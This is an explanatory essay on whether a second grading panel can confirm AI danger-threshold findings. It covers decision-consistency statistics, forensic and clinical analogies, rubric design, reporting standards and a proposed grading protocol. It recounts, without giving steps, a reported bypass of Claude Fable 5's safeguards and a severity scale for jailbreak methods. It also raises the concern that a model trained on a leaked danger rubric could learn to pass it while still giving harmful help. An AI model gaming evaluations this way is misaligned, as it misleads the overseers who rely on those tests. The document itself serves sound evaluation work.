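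A change in a grader's score affects a threshold result only when it moves the output across the cut-off. Suppose outputs scoring 6 or more out of 10 count as dangerous, and qualified graders' scores for the same output vary around its average with a standard deviation of one point. If an output's average is exactly 6, each grader has a 50% chance of flagging it, and two graders agree only half the time. At an average of 7 they agree 73% of the time, and at 8 they agree 96% of the time.

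This is why an evaluation's total score can look stable while many individual verdicts change, as in Ayyagari's repeated runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun, while the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching judges moved the total by up to four points, so a model three points over a threshold with one judge could be under it with another.

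Rankings are also more stable than pass/fail verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policies that AI judges apply. The judges ranked the outputs in much the same order as before, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 between the old and new scores, but 2.9% to 7.4% of the outputs switched between pass and fail. If only 1% of a test's outputs are dangerous, verdict changes at that rate could outnumber the dangerous outputs.

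### How likely is a second panel to agree?

Exam boards face the same question when a candidate scores close to the pass mark. Lee (2005) notes that the 1999 American testing standards recommend estimating how consistent pass/fail decisions would be over two replications of a test. Few candidates sit an exam twice, so statisticians usually estimate this from one sitting. Wolkowitz and Smith define decision consistency as the probability of passing two equivalent exams plus the probability of failing both. For a candidate with an 84% chance of passing each exam, that is 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, the same as for the two graders above.

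Evaluators could publish a similar probability for a threshold result. Suppose four experts each grade all of a model's answers and call 16%, 24%, 28% and 36% of them dangerous. The average is 26%, and the red line is 20%.

1. The standard deviation of the four figures is 8.3 points, so the standard error of their average is 8.3 / √4, or about 4.2 points.
2. A second panel of four would have its own error of about the same size. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is therefore 4.2 × √2, or 5.9 points.
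3. The average is 6 points above the line, which is 1.02 times that standard deviation.
4. With only four experts, the right distribution for turning this into a probability is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation itself. It gives 81%.

A second panel drawn from the same pool of experts, using the same rubric to grade the same answers, would therefore have about a one in five chance of finding no breach. Treating the first panel's 26% as exactly right would raise the estimated chance of finding a breach again to about 93%, but this ignores the chance that the first panel was unusually severe. Larger panels give steadier estimates, but if a result's 95% interval only just excludes the red line, a repeat still has only about a 92% chance of falling on the same side.

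Readers could easily misread the 81% unless the report also gave the first panel's average, the red line, each expert's own figure and the kind of expert in the hypothetical second panel. For the biological plans in the Amazon study, another panel of technical experts would quite probably have stayed below 4%, while another panel of operational experts would almost certainly have gone above it.

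## Can a breach finding stand if a second panel disagrees?

It often can, depending on what the first panel claimed. An evaluator who reports a breach could mean any of three things:

- An existence claim: the model has produced at least one dangerous output.
- A rate claim: dangerous outputs make up more than a certain share of the total, such as 2%.
- A capability claim: the model's general ability has passed a threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

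A claim that a model gave a dangerous answer can rest on one verdict, so one good objection can overturn it. Harmless answers in later tests cannot refute it, so a second panel has to regrade the original answer. A claim about how often a model gives dangerous answers rests on hundreds or thousands of verdicts, and many of them can change without moving the rate much. A claim about what a model is capable of is inferred from several kinds of evidence, and the graders' verdicts may be only a small part of it.

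### What each kind of failure does

| | Existence claim | Rate claim | Capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel lands just across the line | The output is borderline, so the evaluator needs one that both panels flag | Pooling the panels may leave the answer open | Depends on whether the policy requires every test to exceed its limit |
| Second panel rejects the finding outright | Falls, unless something other than the first panel's reading shows danger | Open until someone explains the gap | Stands only on evidence that does not depend on the first panel |
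| First panel reverses itself | Falls or weakens, depending on why | Can survive, because changes in both directions cancel | Depends on whether the graders' standard has changed |
| Nobody can run the judge again | Survives if someone saved the output | Survives for the old outputs, if someone saved the judge's verdicts and error rates | Survives if the tested model is still available |

Claims about rates are often hard to settle when the rate is near the red line. The four experts in the last section's example averaged 26% against a red line of 20%. Suppose four more experts grade the same answers and report 11%, 17%, 20% and 28%, which averages 19%. The developer could truthfully say that the second panel found no breach. But the two averages differ by little more than chance would typically produce, so it makes more sense to pool all eight figures. The pooled average is 22.5%, with a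 95% interval from 16% to 29%. The true rate is more likely to be above the line than below it, but eight experts' figures don't settle whether there was a breach.

For a capability claim, the effect of a near miss depends on how the policy combines tests. Gupta and colleagues required a model to exceed all their criteria, so a breach finding would fail if a second panel scored one measure below its limit. If any single test could trigger a breach, the other tests might still support the finding.

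A unanimous rejection by the second panel weakens a finding far more than a split one. In the last section, an answer that three graders all flagged had a 98% chance of being dangerous. If three more graders of the same quality all pass it, the chance falls to 6%, because dangerous answers are so rare that an answer with an evenly split vote is probably harmless. If one of the new graders flags it and the other two pass it, the chance is still 92%.

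That calculation assumes that the graders err independently while answering the same question. When one panel rejects another's finding, the two may well have answered different questions, as the technical and operational experts in the Amazon study seem to have done. Averaging their figures would give a number that neither panel believes. Before anyone combines their results, someone has to check that both panels read the same outputs, used the same rubric and compared the outputs with the same public sources.

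If the first panel reverses itself, the weight of the new verdict depends on the reason. If an expert discovers that a key instruction in the answer is wrong, her new verdict is better and should replace the old one. If she simply rereads the answer and changes her mind, the two verdicts have equal standing. If she changes her mind after the developer complains, the second verdict is probably worth less than the first.

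If the second panel clears some outputs that the first flagged and flags others that the first cleared, the overall rate of flagged outputs can stay the same, as the control-chart example showed. A claim that the model produced at least one dangerous output is in doubt if it relies on an output that the second panel cleared, but the evaluator can base the claim on any output that both panels flagged. If the panel has become stricter, the evaluator has to regrade earlier models' outputs before claiming that the new model is more dangerous.

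When a provider retires a model-based judge, nobody can repeat its grading, though this doesn't contradict the finding. Another judge or a human panel can still grade the saved outputs. If the second grading gives a different breach rate, the evaluator cannot tell which grading is wrong. If the developer saved only a total score, outsiders cannot check the finding.

### Fingerprints and the value of a second examiner

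Fingerprint examiners also make expert judgments by eye, and researchers can test them because they know whose finger left each print. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print, the often smudged kind people leave on objects, and a clean reference print. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the pair inconclusive.

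The fingerprint examiners declared a false match six times in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of them made that mistake at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six.

This strongly supports asking a second panel, provided that it works independently. Examiners in real cases have not always done so. In 2004 the FBI linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. The Spanish police disagreed, and then matched the print to another man. The FBI withdrew its finding after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. Its confirming examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion, whereas the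 Spanish police made their own comparison.

Ulery and colleagues also tested whether examiners agree with themselves. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), 72 of the examiners re-judged 25 of their earlier pairs about seven months later. They repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four false matches included in the retest, but 30% of the wrong exclusions. The changes clustered on some difficult pairs, and the researchers attributed much of the variation to examiners having to choose a category in borderline cases.

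If weapons experts behave similarly, those who reverse a verdict will more often be unsure than convinced they were wrong. A form that offers only "dangerous" and "not dangerous" would record both cases the same way.

### A test for subjective methods

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) said expert comparison methods must be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels good enough for their purpose. For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST said only "black-box" studies could establish this. In these studies, many examiners judge many cases whose answers the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors without asking how the examiners reached their decisions. PCAST wanted several such studies from independent groups, as well as evidence that the examiner in a given case could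 apply the method reliably and had done so.

Fingerprint comparison passed PCAST's review, with a warning about errors. PCAST excluded inconclusive decisions and calculated a false-match rate of about 1 in 600 in the 2011 study, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, the rate could have been as high as 1 in 18. Firearms analysis fell short because PCAST found only one suitable study, and bite-mark comparison failed badly.

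The FBI complained that PCAST had ignored much of the published research, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit. In 2021 the department argued that black-box studies were not the only way to establish error rates and that no single set of study designs should decide whether a method was valid. In *Finding the Way Forward for Forensic Science in the US*, Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017) made the deeper objection that examiners should report how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another, instead of declaring a match and attaching an error rate.

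That objection applies well to danger judgments, where a yes-or-no rating discards the grader's doubt. Graders of weapons advice would find PCAST's own test almost impossible to pass, because nobody has a large set of outputs known to be dangerous in practice. Graders of cyberattacks could take it, at least on whether an exploit works. Some findings about weapons can still be useful, because PCAST was writing about criminal trials, in which a false match can put an innocent person in prison, while a false alarm about a model might only delay its release.

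### Second opinions in clinical trials

Large drug trials routinely have a second group of experts review the first group's judgments. Doctors at each hospital report events such as heart attacks, and a central committee decides which reports meet the trial's definition of the event. Typically, two members review a patient's records without knowing which treatment the patient received, and a third member or the full committee settles any disagreement.

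A second panel later reviewed how a committee had classified events in the RECORD trial, which compared the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with older treatments in 4,447 patients. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had questioned the classifications, and the agency, which restricted the drug in 2010, required a new review by specialists who did not know the patients' treatments. Mahaffey and colleagues (2013) reported in *Results of a Reevaluation of Cardiovascular Outcomes in the RECORD Trial* that the new hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 0.95, compared with 0.93 originally (1 means no difference between treatments). The FDA then eased its restrictions.

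The second panel settled the dispute about classification, but the trial was still the same size. The new 95% interval ran from 0.78 to 1.17, so the drug might still have raised the risk by as much as 17%. Regrading the same AI outputs can likewise show that the first panel read them fairly, but not that the evaluators tested enough of them.

Committees also change the results less than one might expect given their cost. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) compared treatment effects based on central committees' judgments with those based on the hospitals' own reports, and found no difference on average across 47 trials. One likely reason is that misclassified heart attacks occur in both of the groups a trial compares, so they largely cancel out of the ratio.

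A red line of "no more than 2% dangerous answers" has no comparison group, so every grading error affects the result. Weapons-planning trials compare a model-assisted group with an internet-only group. If a second panel gave every plan half the first panel's score, the model-assisted group's score would still be the same multiple of the internet-only group's. The disagreement would therefore not change a finding based on a threshold set as a multiple, as Anthropic's was for Claude Opus 4, but it might change one based on a fixed limit such as the Amazon study's 4%.

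### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers can avoid much of the argument over whether a finding stands by adding protections before they make the finding. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against theft of the model and against help with weapons. Anthropic called this precautionary because the model's improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out weapons uplift for people with basic science backgrounds. Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

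OpenAI went through a similar stage with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions throughout training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further expert-led tests, OpenAI said that the model met the threshold.

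The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days and made less practical difference than the wording suggests, because OpenAI had already imposed many of the controls. OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical finding, having concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as both the company's first Critical model and the most capable model it had broadly deployed. If a second panel had disputed the label in September, the safeguards would probably have stayed.

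A second panel cannot easily overturn a "cannot rule out" finding, because that finding describes the evidence as much as the model. In the earlier example, the first four experts' average of 26% has a 95% interval from 13% to 39%. A panel of four with the same spread of opinion would have to average less than about 7% for its whole interval to fall below a red line of 20%. With so few experts, nearly any worrying model will remain in doubt. This gives a developer who wants to remove costly safeguards a reason to pay for better tests, but it also means that weak testing can look like evidence of danger.

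A developer can have doubts and still find that a threshold has not been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Two companies with the same doubts could therefore publish opposite-sounding findings, depending on whether their policies require proof of danger or proof of safety.

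### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a judgment of danger that Anthropic disputed. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials two days later with a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

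Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government used export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using either model without permission. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already public, and said that other models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight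 could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave it to her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

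The episode shows how two sides can accept most of the same facts and disagree about danger, though it is not a failed regrading, because nobody has described a panel, rubric or score behind the government's decision. Both sides accepted that Amazon had found a way round the safeguards and that the underlying model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks. Anthropic judged the outputs, which added little to what weaker models could do. The government seems to have judged the breach in the safeguards, which might have let users reach more of the model's abilities, and running the code could not settle whether it would have.

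Anthropic's eight-model test is the best public evidence that the reported outputs were not very dangerous, but it comes from the company with the most to lose and does not show what else the same method might have produced. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the changes it made. The government published no comparable account.

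The government lifted the controls on 30 June without resolving the disagreement. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promise to "proactively deter and address" security risks and its agreement to work on standards for future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. A second panel that tried the method on Fable 5 today would therefore almost always fail, but that would not show whether the government was right in June.

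Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for methods of bypassing safeguards, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score how much a method adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. If the method adds nothing, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for what it adds to existing tools. The scale could make future disputes clearer, but Anthropic drafted it while being a party to this one, and it gives great weight to added capability, where Anthropic's case was strongest.

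One of Anthropic's examples shows how two panels could disagree and both be right. In it, a model finds a famous software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, and again today, when every scanner detects it. The severity drops to zero although the model has done the same thing. A second panel that regrades an old finding therefore needs to compare the model with the tools available at the time. Under the draft, graders can also raise the level above the initial calculation but cannot lower it. If two analysts calculate different levels, the lowest level graders can assign depends on whose calculation counts as the initial one.

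### Who should bear the doubt?

In its June objections, Anthropic came close to saying that a finding should not stand unless the accuser can prove it. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. A good statistical argument also supports this view, since most flags are false when danger is rare.

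The developer has the model, the records and often the experts, so it can raise doubt more easily than an outsider can remove it. Suppose each new panel would independently confirm a genuine breach 80% of the time. A developer that commissioned three panels would then have a 49% chance of getting at least one that disagreed. An accuser could likewise keep asking panels until one found danger. To prevent this, both sides would have to accept the result of a panel chosen in advance, or count every panel that anyone consulted. Raman and colleagues favour "affirmative safety", in which the developer has to show that its model is safe. That removes the developer's advantage, but it would make approval very hard to get in fields where experts regularly disagree.

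Another answer is that a finding stands if independent evidence supports it. OpenAI's finding on Astra fits this view. Experts obtained working exploits against well-defended software, and these would still work even if a second panel thought them unimpressive. In another test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. If the maintainers confirm and fix those flaws, people with no stake in the Critical label will have checked part of the evidence.

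Working exploits can prove an existence claim without proving a capability claim. Deciding what counts as "many" in OpenAI's definition still takes judgment. The Fable case also shows that working code does little to settle a dispute about what the model adds. For weapons advice, there may be no evidence comparable to a working exploit.

A regulator could also adopt a third verdict, "not established", for cases like the pooled panels, whose interval of 16% to 29% includes the 20% threshold. Forensic practice offers a precedent, since fingerprint examiners already use "inconclusive" and often switch to it when they re-examine prints. The third verdict would stop developers from presenting a narrow dissent as proof of safety and accusers from presenting a narrow majority as proof of danger.

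A third verdict, "not established", is useful only if it has consequences. Scottish juries could long choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", but both led to acquittal and the law never defined the difference. The Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish "not proven". A developer that preferred "not established" to a breach could also get that verdict by hiring a very small panel, which would make the uncertainty interval wide. The regulator would need to say in advance what follows a "not established" verdict, such as a larger regrading by a fixed date, with temporary safeguards until then.

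The last position is that an unconfirmed finding justifies precautions, mainly those temporary safeguards, but no penalty. Raman and colleagues come closest to arguing for it. They want margins of safety in thresholds, prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds, and would err on the side of safety when data are scarce. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 show how this can work, because the company could remove them if it turned out to be wrong. The same reasoning would not support a fine or a public declaration that the company had broken its commitments, since those are much harder to take back.

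Precautions have drawbacks. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow some legitimate work. A measure that is legally a precaution can still act as a penalty. The export controls on Fable 5 carried no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, but customers lost the model for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic's foreign staff were barred from using it too. Such controls would be less like a penalty if they lapsed after two weeks unless a second panel confirmed the danger. Officials might reply that they cannot always show secret evidence to an outside panel, or assemble qualified graders that quickly.

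## How can grading be set up so that a second panel can check it?

To check the first panel's grading, a second panel needs the outputs, the rubric and each grader's own scores. If the first panel kept only an average, the second can still form its own opinion of the model but cannot find out where the two panels differ, or why.

### Narrow questions with example answers

A rubric that tells graders to "rate from 1 to 5 how useful this answer is to a beginner" leaves them to decide what useful means. For the bread answers, an evaluator could replace it with narrow questions:

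- Does the answer give an oven temperature?
- Is that temperature right for 2,500 metres above sea level?
- Does the answer say how long the dough should rise?
- Would any instruction in it ruin the loaf?

Each question comes with an example that passes and one that fails. "Bake at 220°C" passes the first question and "use a hot oven" fails it. If two panels reach opposite verdicts, anyone can see which question they answered differently. The last question keeps graders from overlooking one mistake that ruins the result among many correct details.

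OpenAI used similar rules for its biology benchmark *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which has 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion covers one claim, and a grader must be able to mark it as met or not met from the response alone. Reviewers accepted a task only if it had a verifiable answer or at least 90% of domain experts agreed on it. A rubric for weapons advice could use the same test, but experts may disagree on the most important question, such as whether a novice would succeed. Dropping that question would make the rubric more reliable, but it would no longer measure that part of the danger.

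*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, 2024) describes a stricter scoring scale that Britain's AI Security Institute tried. Scores run from 0 to 10, and an answer reaches a level only if it meets every requirement of the levels below. A missing essential step caps the score, however good the rest of the answer is. An AI judge graded each answer ten times, and the institute took the median. Answers that scored 5 or more counted as "feasible", and two experts checked a small random sample of those.

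In a harmless test task about modifying petunias, the experts marked down more than 70% of the "feasible" answers they checked. One common reason was that the rubric required answers to name a particular component, which the judge often waived and the experts did not. The experts were following the rubric closely, so the disagreement was about how strictly to apply that line. Pencharz and colleagues suggest either deleting the line, if the detail does not affect success, or stating that a generic answer is wrong. They also warn that a valid method missing from the rubric gets a low score, and that little of the work on one rubric carries over to the next task.

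### Does a clearer rubric make graders right?

Clearer rubrics can raise agreement without improving the verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) reports a test with five AI judges from three companies. Han and Kim split rubrics into small clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had an AI model rewrite only those. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

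| Change after rewriting the disputed clauses | News summaries | Medical conversations | Chat about a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges (alpha) | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Agreement with human ratings | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

Only the gain in alpha on news summaries, from 0.577 to about 0.646, met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting the control clauses produced almost none of that gain, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. Presenting the original rubric as a list of small clauses slightly lowered alpha on two of the three datasets.

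*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) had more success revising grading instructions, using reasoning inferred from human ratings. The average ICC among four AI judges rose from 0.580 to 0.621, and their rank correlation with people (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Ignoring ties, that means the judges and people put about 68 of every 100 pairs of answers in the same order, up from 66. Using human ratings probably helped, since Han and Kim deliberately used none. Han and Kim also cite Huynh and colleagues, who found that representative examples and a separate prompt for each criterion tend to help, while more complex rubrics tend to hurt.

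None of these studies graded danger, and the graders were AI models. The closest before-and-after evidence for human graders is *HarmPot*, where part of the gain in agreement came from merging categories. Coarser scales also raise agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled 25 cases on five levels with a kappa of 0.54. Reducing the same labels to yes or no raised kappa to 0.68. A weapons rubric can therefore look more reliable after a revision that only discards detail. Evaluators need some outputs with known answers to tell whether a revision helped.

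### Practice, blinding and repeats

Graders should practise on a reference set before scoring the real outputs. Han and Kim made every judge first score 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad, and failed any judge that ever ranked a bad item above its good counterpart. They also replaced one model because it failed a check on the format of its answers. They later traced that fault to the provider's batch system, which had not enforced the required format, and could do so only because they had recorded each failure.

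Graders can practise on harmless stand-ins for dangerous outputs. Evaluators should keep practice items out of the final test, because graders who discuss an item during training will agree on it afterwards. Training also pulls graders towards the views of whoever wrote the reference answers, so someone else should train the second panel.

Graders also need to work without knowing which model wrote an answer or how other graders scored it. The FBI's fingerprint error in the Madrid case shows why, since the confirming examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion. Removing a model's name may not be enough, because an expert may recognise a company's style of headings and lists. Mixing in answers from older models and from people makes guessing less useful. Graders should also not know the red line or how many outputs the panel has already flagged.

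Hidden repeats, perhaps one output in six, show how much of a disagreement between panels is only the ordinary wobble of each member.

### Rules and records

Evaluators should decide how to handle disagreements before seeing any. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates good practice with an invented example in which graders discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the answer if they cannot agree, which removes 7% of answers. Dropping contested answers may suit an exam, but in danger grading they are often the ones nearest the cut-off, so keeping them and counting them separately is safer.

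Agreement should be calculated from the scores graders give before any discussion. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* does this on the ground that figures from before discussion reflect the rubric's reliability, while figures from afterward reflect a negotiated consensus.

Evaluators who use an AI judge need to fix and record its exact version. OpenAI's 2026 safety report *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that the company's graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. OpenAI's comparison table uses fresh results for the older models. Similarly, when a judge's version changes, an evaluator who has saved the old outputs can regrade them with the new version.

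Saved outputs matter even more when the test conditions were temporary. SecureBio had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. A second panel could not recreate those answers from the public product, but with the saved text it could grade them months later.

Outsiders also need to know that nobody changed the rubric after seeing the results. Han and Kim put their rubrics, judge settings and sample into a sealed file and published part of its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any later edit would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a secret weapons rubric, and a cleared panel could later check that it had received the original. Han and Kim registered their plan only with themselves, so depositing the file with an outside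 body would be a stronger safeguard.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Six of STREAM's 28 criteria concern the grading of open-ended answers. A report earns half a point for the minimum and a full point for more detail.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how the evaluators recruited them |
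| Human grading process | Summary of the rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item and the rule for disagreements |
| Agreement between people | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa or alpha |
| AI judge | The underlying model | Any modifications to it |
| AI grading process | Summary of the rubric and instructions | An example prompt, the number of runs and how evaluators combined them |
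| Check on the AI judge | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another judge | An agreement statistic and the share of the test compared |

STREAM is a good checklist for readers, but a lenient one for breach findings. A developer can earn half a point by writing that agreement was high, and can earn full credit for explaining why it did not check the AI judge. None of the six criteria requires developers to report agreement on the flagged outputs alone or to keep individual scores. STREAM also covers only benchmark tests, which leaves out expert testing sessions and uplift trials, where human judgment matters most. STREAM states that it measures the quality of reporting, so a flawed evaluation can score well.

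Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to three reports from spring 2025. On each report's best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude 4 report 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. On OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions, where answers need a grader, the o3 report met only 8 of 22. The three reports together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria on some test, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other's reporting practices. No report gave an example question or specified what result would have changed its conclusion.

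These totals combine all the subjects, so a report could reach 11 of 23 without giving any agreement statistic. The scoring also required judgment. Two analysts usually rated each test independently, and the three authors settled differences by discussion or occasionally by vote. The companies could then object. The paper gives no figure for how often the analysts agreed before discussion.

Published STREAM scores for 2026 reports are hard to find. In 2026, OpenAI gave a joint verdict from its two pandemic experts and Anthropic gave its panel's median, which suggests that reports still don't show how much experts agree. *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects published test results of all kinds, found that 78% of results leave out at least one detail of the set-up needed to rerun the test.

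### What official bodies ask

In July 2026 joint guidance came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the government AI institutes of Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* says evaluators should check AI judges against human scores on a representative sample. They should use the same rubrics and graders for every model they compare, keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, and record the provider, version and settings. The network also suggests using several judges and calculating their agreement, but sets no minimum.

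A representative sample is the wrong choice when danger is rare. If 1% of outputs are dangerous, a random 200 will contain about two, far too few to show whether the judge catches dangerous ones. The guidance also leaves out expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it covers very little of what a human danger panel does. It builds on a draft that NIST, the American standards agency, opened for comment in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST describes adoption as voluntary and says it expects to cover other types of evaluation later.

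The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. The institutes' network notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company might claim reproducibility by running the same judge on the same outputs again, but that would not show whether other graders agree.

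The Code also requires independent external evaluators. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a model "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied and another for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Weapons experts are scarce enough that the second exemption could excuse many companies from the requirement.

### Secret outputs, scarce experts and exposed rubrics

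The most obvious obstacle to a second panel's check is that dangerous outputs cannot be shared freely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three levels in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Companies publish general methods, main findings and limitations, share detailed methods and analysis with trusted networks, and keep specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets to themselves. Under this scheme, agreement statistics could mostly be public, while the rubric would go to the trusted network. The forum notes that the level can change with the results, since a public finding that a model gives excellent weapons advice could attract malicious users.

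STREAM proposes third-party attestation, in which the developer omits a sensitive detail from its report, shows it to an independent body such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The statement can establish that a rubric exists and that the experts had the stated qualifications, but it can establish that other experts would give the same scores only if the body has some of the outputs regraded. Regrading requires a cleared panel, whose members have permission to read the material and do so on a secure site. Officials could let such a panel see secret evidence without releasing it, which partly answers the objection that they cannot show their evidence to outsiders.

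Evaluators can also test the method in public on harmless material, as the AI Security Institute did with its petunia task. Anyone can examine those answers, repeat the grading and see how often the experts agree. A panel that cannot agree about petunias is unlikely to do better on a harder subject such as weapons, though agreement about petunias would not prove that the same experts agree about weapons.

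Qualified graders are few, and many have worked for the developer whose model they would judge. The shortage may be less severe for narrow questions. OpenAI found 453 reviewers for LifeSciBench, 97% of them with doctorates, and an ordinary biologist can check many technical steps without seeing the whole plan. Only a few cleared experts would then have to judge how dangerous the steps are in combination. Splitting the work risks missing errors that appear only when someone reads the plan from start to finish.

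An expert who has worked for the developer can still be a grader if the report discloses that work. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave a panel of people who have seen little of what current models can do. A government institute could choose and pay the graders, so that their next contract does not depend on the verdict. It could also mix experts with and without ties and publish how often each group flags outputs as dangerous, although small panels would reveal only large differences.

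Rubrics are themselves a hazard, because a complete list of correct steps is close to a set of instructions. Liu and colleagues say they restricted the release of LifeSciBench material that could create biological risks. STREAM lets developers redact examples as long as readers can still see how hard the task is.

A leaked rubric can also become training material. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics for both training and testing models, and two rounds of automatic revision raised their alignment with expert-written rubrics by 17.6%. If a developer trained a model on a danger rubric, the model could learn to pass by leaving out the listed steps while still helping in another way. Keeping the detailed rubric with an outside institute makes this harder. The second panel could also write its own questions for some of the outputs. A large gap between scores on the old and new questions would be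 a warning sign of such training.

### A protocol for 200 outputs

Suppose a model has given 4,000 answers in a weapons test, and an AI judge with a fixed version has flagged 200 of them.

1. The evaluators write the rubric, the formula that turns item answers into a verdict, and the rule for disagreements. They deposit these with a government institute and publish the fingerprint.
2. They draw 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers at random, remove the model's name and shuffle them.
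3. Six experts practise for a day on 20 harmless answers. No more than two of the six have worked for the developer.
4. Three experts grade each answer alone. There are 20 possible trios among six people, so each trio gets ten answers. Each expert grades 100 answers, and any two experts share 40.
5. Each expert also regrades 20 answers without being told. At 15 minutes per answer, the work takes 30 hours per expert.
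6. The institute locks the scores and calculates agreement. Where a trio splits, a seventh expert settles only factual items that a reference source can answer. If the split remains, the answer stays in the results as contested, and nobody's score changes.
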